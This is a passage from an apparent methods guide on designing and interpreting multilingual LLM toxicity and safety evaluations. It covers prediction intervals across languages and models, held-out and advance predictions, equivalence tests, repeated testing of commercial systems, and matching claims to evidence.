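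Most of the improvement comes from knowing σ_L better. If we knew it was exactly 0.08, five languages would already give an interval of −0.37 to −0.03. But an observed standard deviation of 0.08 across five languages is compatible with a true one from about 0.05 to 0.23. More languages can't shrink the interval indefinitely, because the languages themselves differ, and even with hundreds of them it would run from −0.36 to −0.04.

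Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine trials from different hospitals. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 reviews that had assumed the true effect was the same in every trial, and found that in 26 of them the effect may have varied moderately or greatly between trials.

The prediction interval depends on several assumptions:

- **The new language resembles those in the study.** This is the most important assumption and the hardest to check. Twenty European languages say little about Yoruba, however narrow the interval is. Researchers rarely choose languages at random, so they should describe the kind of language their sample represents.
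- **The effects follow a bell curve.** One language in which the method fails completely would break this assumption, and a small sample could easily miss it.
- **The languages count as independent.** If many are related, the interval is too narrow.
- **The scorer works equally well in each language.** Otherwise σ_L partly measures differences in the scorer.
- **The effect has room to occur.** A language with an average toxicity of 0.10 can't improve by 0.20. If the languages start at very different levels, it is better to analyse percentage reductions.

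The formula is also unreliable with few languages. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, tested a closely related formula and found that, with few studies, its intervals contained the true effect in a new study less often than intended. Their alternative, based on repeated simulation, came close to the intended 95%. A team with five languages should use a similar method.

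Information about the new language can narrow the interval. In mGPT, similarity to English had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity. If the same correlation held in the 20-language example, the unexplained variation would fall from 0.08 to about 0.055, and the interval for a language of average similarity would be roughly −0.32 to −0.08.

Such predictors need testing in a crossed design, because a correlation over all combinations of model and language can mislead. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared ten models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where models scored higher on a general knowledge test (a correlation of −0.47). After the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. A model's knowledge score in a particular language therefore added almost nothing to what the averages already predicted.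 The benchmark's prompts also differ by country, so it can't separate the effect of a language from that of the country.

### Predictions made in advance

Once researchers have seen the results, they can easily explain why a method worked in Korean and failed in Czech. They can guard against this by setting aside some languages and models and publishing a dated prediction for them before running the test. The prediction should include a range, such as "toxicity in Swahili will fall by between 0.03 and 0.37", and the result that would count as a failure.

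Researchers need to hold out whole languages and whole model families to test whether a result carries over to new ones. If the study has already used other Swahili prompts, a test on new Swahili prompts only shows that the result holds in Swahili. Material can also leak into the held-out part in less obvious ways. Qiu first split maths templates by difficulty level, but at least 28 of the roughly 35 original questions in the pilot had also reached the held-out part through another level. Splitting by original question hardly changed the main result, but nobody could have known this beforehand. In a toxicity study, a shared prompt and its translations should stay on the same side of the split.

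*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* shows how much harder it is to predict results for a new language or model family than to predict randomly held-out results. The researchers' statistical model had an AUC of 0.94 (0.5 is chance) when they held out random results, 0.88 when they held out a whole language and 0.83 when they held out a whole model family. For a new family, looking up how often other models had failed on the same prompt in the same language did better, at 0.86. A study should therefore always compare its prediction with a simple rule, such as "the effect will equal the average so far".

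The most detailed test of this kind concerns school mathematics. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) held out each of 15 languages in turn and predicted every model's score from its size, the language's resources and similar features. The typical error was 6.0 percentage points, 39% lower than the error from using a simple average. They could predict how hard a language is on average to within 3.2 points, but their predictions for individual models were sometimes far off. One model with 70 billion parameters was predicted to score 75% in English but scored 23%.

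Some of this error is unavoidable. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026), a paper on predicting outcomes in new hospitals, explains that nobody can estimate how a new group differs from the average without data from that group. But Enevoldsen and colleagues needed only ten question templates in the new language to cut the typical error from 6.0 to 4.2 points.

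One miss doesn't refute a method, because if each of four held-out languages has a 95% chance of falling within its interval, the chance of at least one miss is 19%. Two or more misses would happen only about 1% of the time, so they would be good reason to think that the intervals are too narrow or that the new languages differ from the old ones. A method can also avoid misses by producing very wide intervals, so the researchers should report the size of the errors as well.

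The hardest test of whether a finding carries over to other models is to publish a prediction about a model that doesn't exist yet. Nobody can have adjusted the method to suit that model, and the wait is short because several new models come out each season.

### Showing that two effects are nearly the same

An equivalence test can show that a method works about equally well in two languages, because it checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. Researchers often claim equal performance because the difference wasn't statistically significant, but this is poor evidence, since a small or noisy study will nearly always produce that result.

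The team first chooses a margin. If the method lowers toxicity by 0.20 in English, a margin of 0.05 means accepting anything from 0.15 to 0.25 in Hindi. The effects count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. (The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two tests at the 5% level, one for each end.) The measured difference is 0.02 in each of these cases:

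| Standard error | 95% interval | Significant? | 90% interval | Equivalent within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | −0.06 to 0.10 | No | −0.05 to 0.09 | No |
| 0.015 | −0.01 to 0.05 | No | 0.00 to 0.04 | Yes |
| 0.008 | 0.00 to 0.04 | Yes | 0.01 to 0.03 | Yes |

The top row is an inconclusive result, which many small studies get. In the bottom row, the difference is real but too small to matter. The team must set the margin before seeing the results, because a wide enough margin would make almost any two effects count as equivalent. The margin should also be based on what users would notice.

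Equivalence on average isn't enough when models react in opposite ways, as they did with the Chinese stories. The team should test each model separately or report how much the difference varies between models. The even stronger claim that the effect is much the same in *all* similar languages would require the prediction interval to fit within the margin. With a standard deviation of 0.08 between languages, it couldn't fit within a margin of 0.05, however many prompts or languages the team tested.

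### Repeating the study later

A study of a commercial system should report when it tested the system, and it must repeat the test later to support a claim that the result lasts. A reasonable plan is to rerun a fixed part of the study after three, six and twelve months, with the same prompts and settings. The team should keep all the raw output, as Kishore recommends, so that it can score old and new texts together.

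Each repeat should include both of the conditions being compared. Suppose a polite system prompt lowered toxicity from 0.30 to 0.10 in January, and in July a new version of the system still scores 0.10 with the prompt but only 0.12 without it. The prompt's effect has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.02, and a team that tested only with the prompt would have missed this.

### A design for a small budget

A small team should cut prompts and continuations before it cuts languages. It could use three open models from different families, eight languages, 100 shared and 50 local prompts per language, and four continuations per prompt. Running this with and without the method produces 28,800 continuations, about a sixteenth of the larger study. One validated open-weight scorer is enough if people also rate 100 outputs in each language. Jain and colleagues released a smaller set of 5,000 prompts per language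 for teams with limited computing power, which could supply some of the shared prompts after the usual inspection.

The loss of precision is small. If the standard error within each language doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, the standard error of the average over eight languages rises from 0.0285 to 0.0292. The prediction interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.00, so in this example eight languages are roughly the minimum for predicting even the direction of the effect in a new language.

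The team can then test a commercial system in the two or three languages where the open models disagreed most. If the team can't afford a validated scorer in some language, native speakers can judge 200 outputs from each condition. If the share of toxic outputs fell from 30% to 10%, the margin of error on that drop would be about eight points, easily small enough to confirm the direction.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

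The table gives the widest claim that each kind of evidence permits, assuming sound prompts and a validated scorer.

| Evidence | Widest claim |
|---|---|
| One model, one language | The method lowered toxicity in this model and language, on prompts like these |
| One model, several languages, confidence interval below zero | It lowers toxicity on average in this model, in languages like these |
| One model, many languages, prediction interval below zero | It should lower toxicity in this model in nearly any similar language |
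| Many models, one language, prediction interval below zero | It should work in nearly any similar model, in this language |
| Crossed design, prediction interval for a new model in a new language below zero | It should work in nearly any similar model and language |
| The same, and advance predictions held up in new languages and model families | The same claim, with much better support, including for the kinds of language and model held out |
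| No significant difference between two languages | None about equality |
| Equivalence test passed for two languages | The effects in these two languages differ by less than the margin |
| Commercial system tested once | The result holds for that version and those settings, on that date |
| Commercial system tested repeatedly | The result held for the versions tested over that period |

The fifth row is hard to reach because the interval has to cover variation between languages, variation between models and the interaction between the two. With the standard deviations used above (0.08, 0.06 and 0.05), ten languages and six models would give an interval of about −0.43 to +0.03, even if the team knew all three figures exactly. The study would then support a claim about the method's average effect of 0.20, but not a claim that the method will work for a new model in a new language. Anyone with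 that combination would still have to run a small test of their own.
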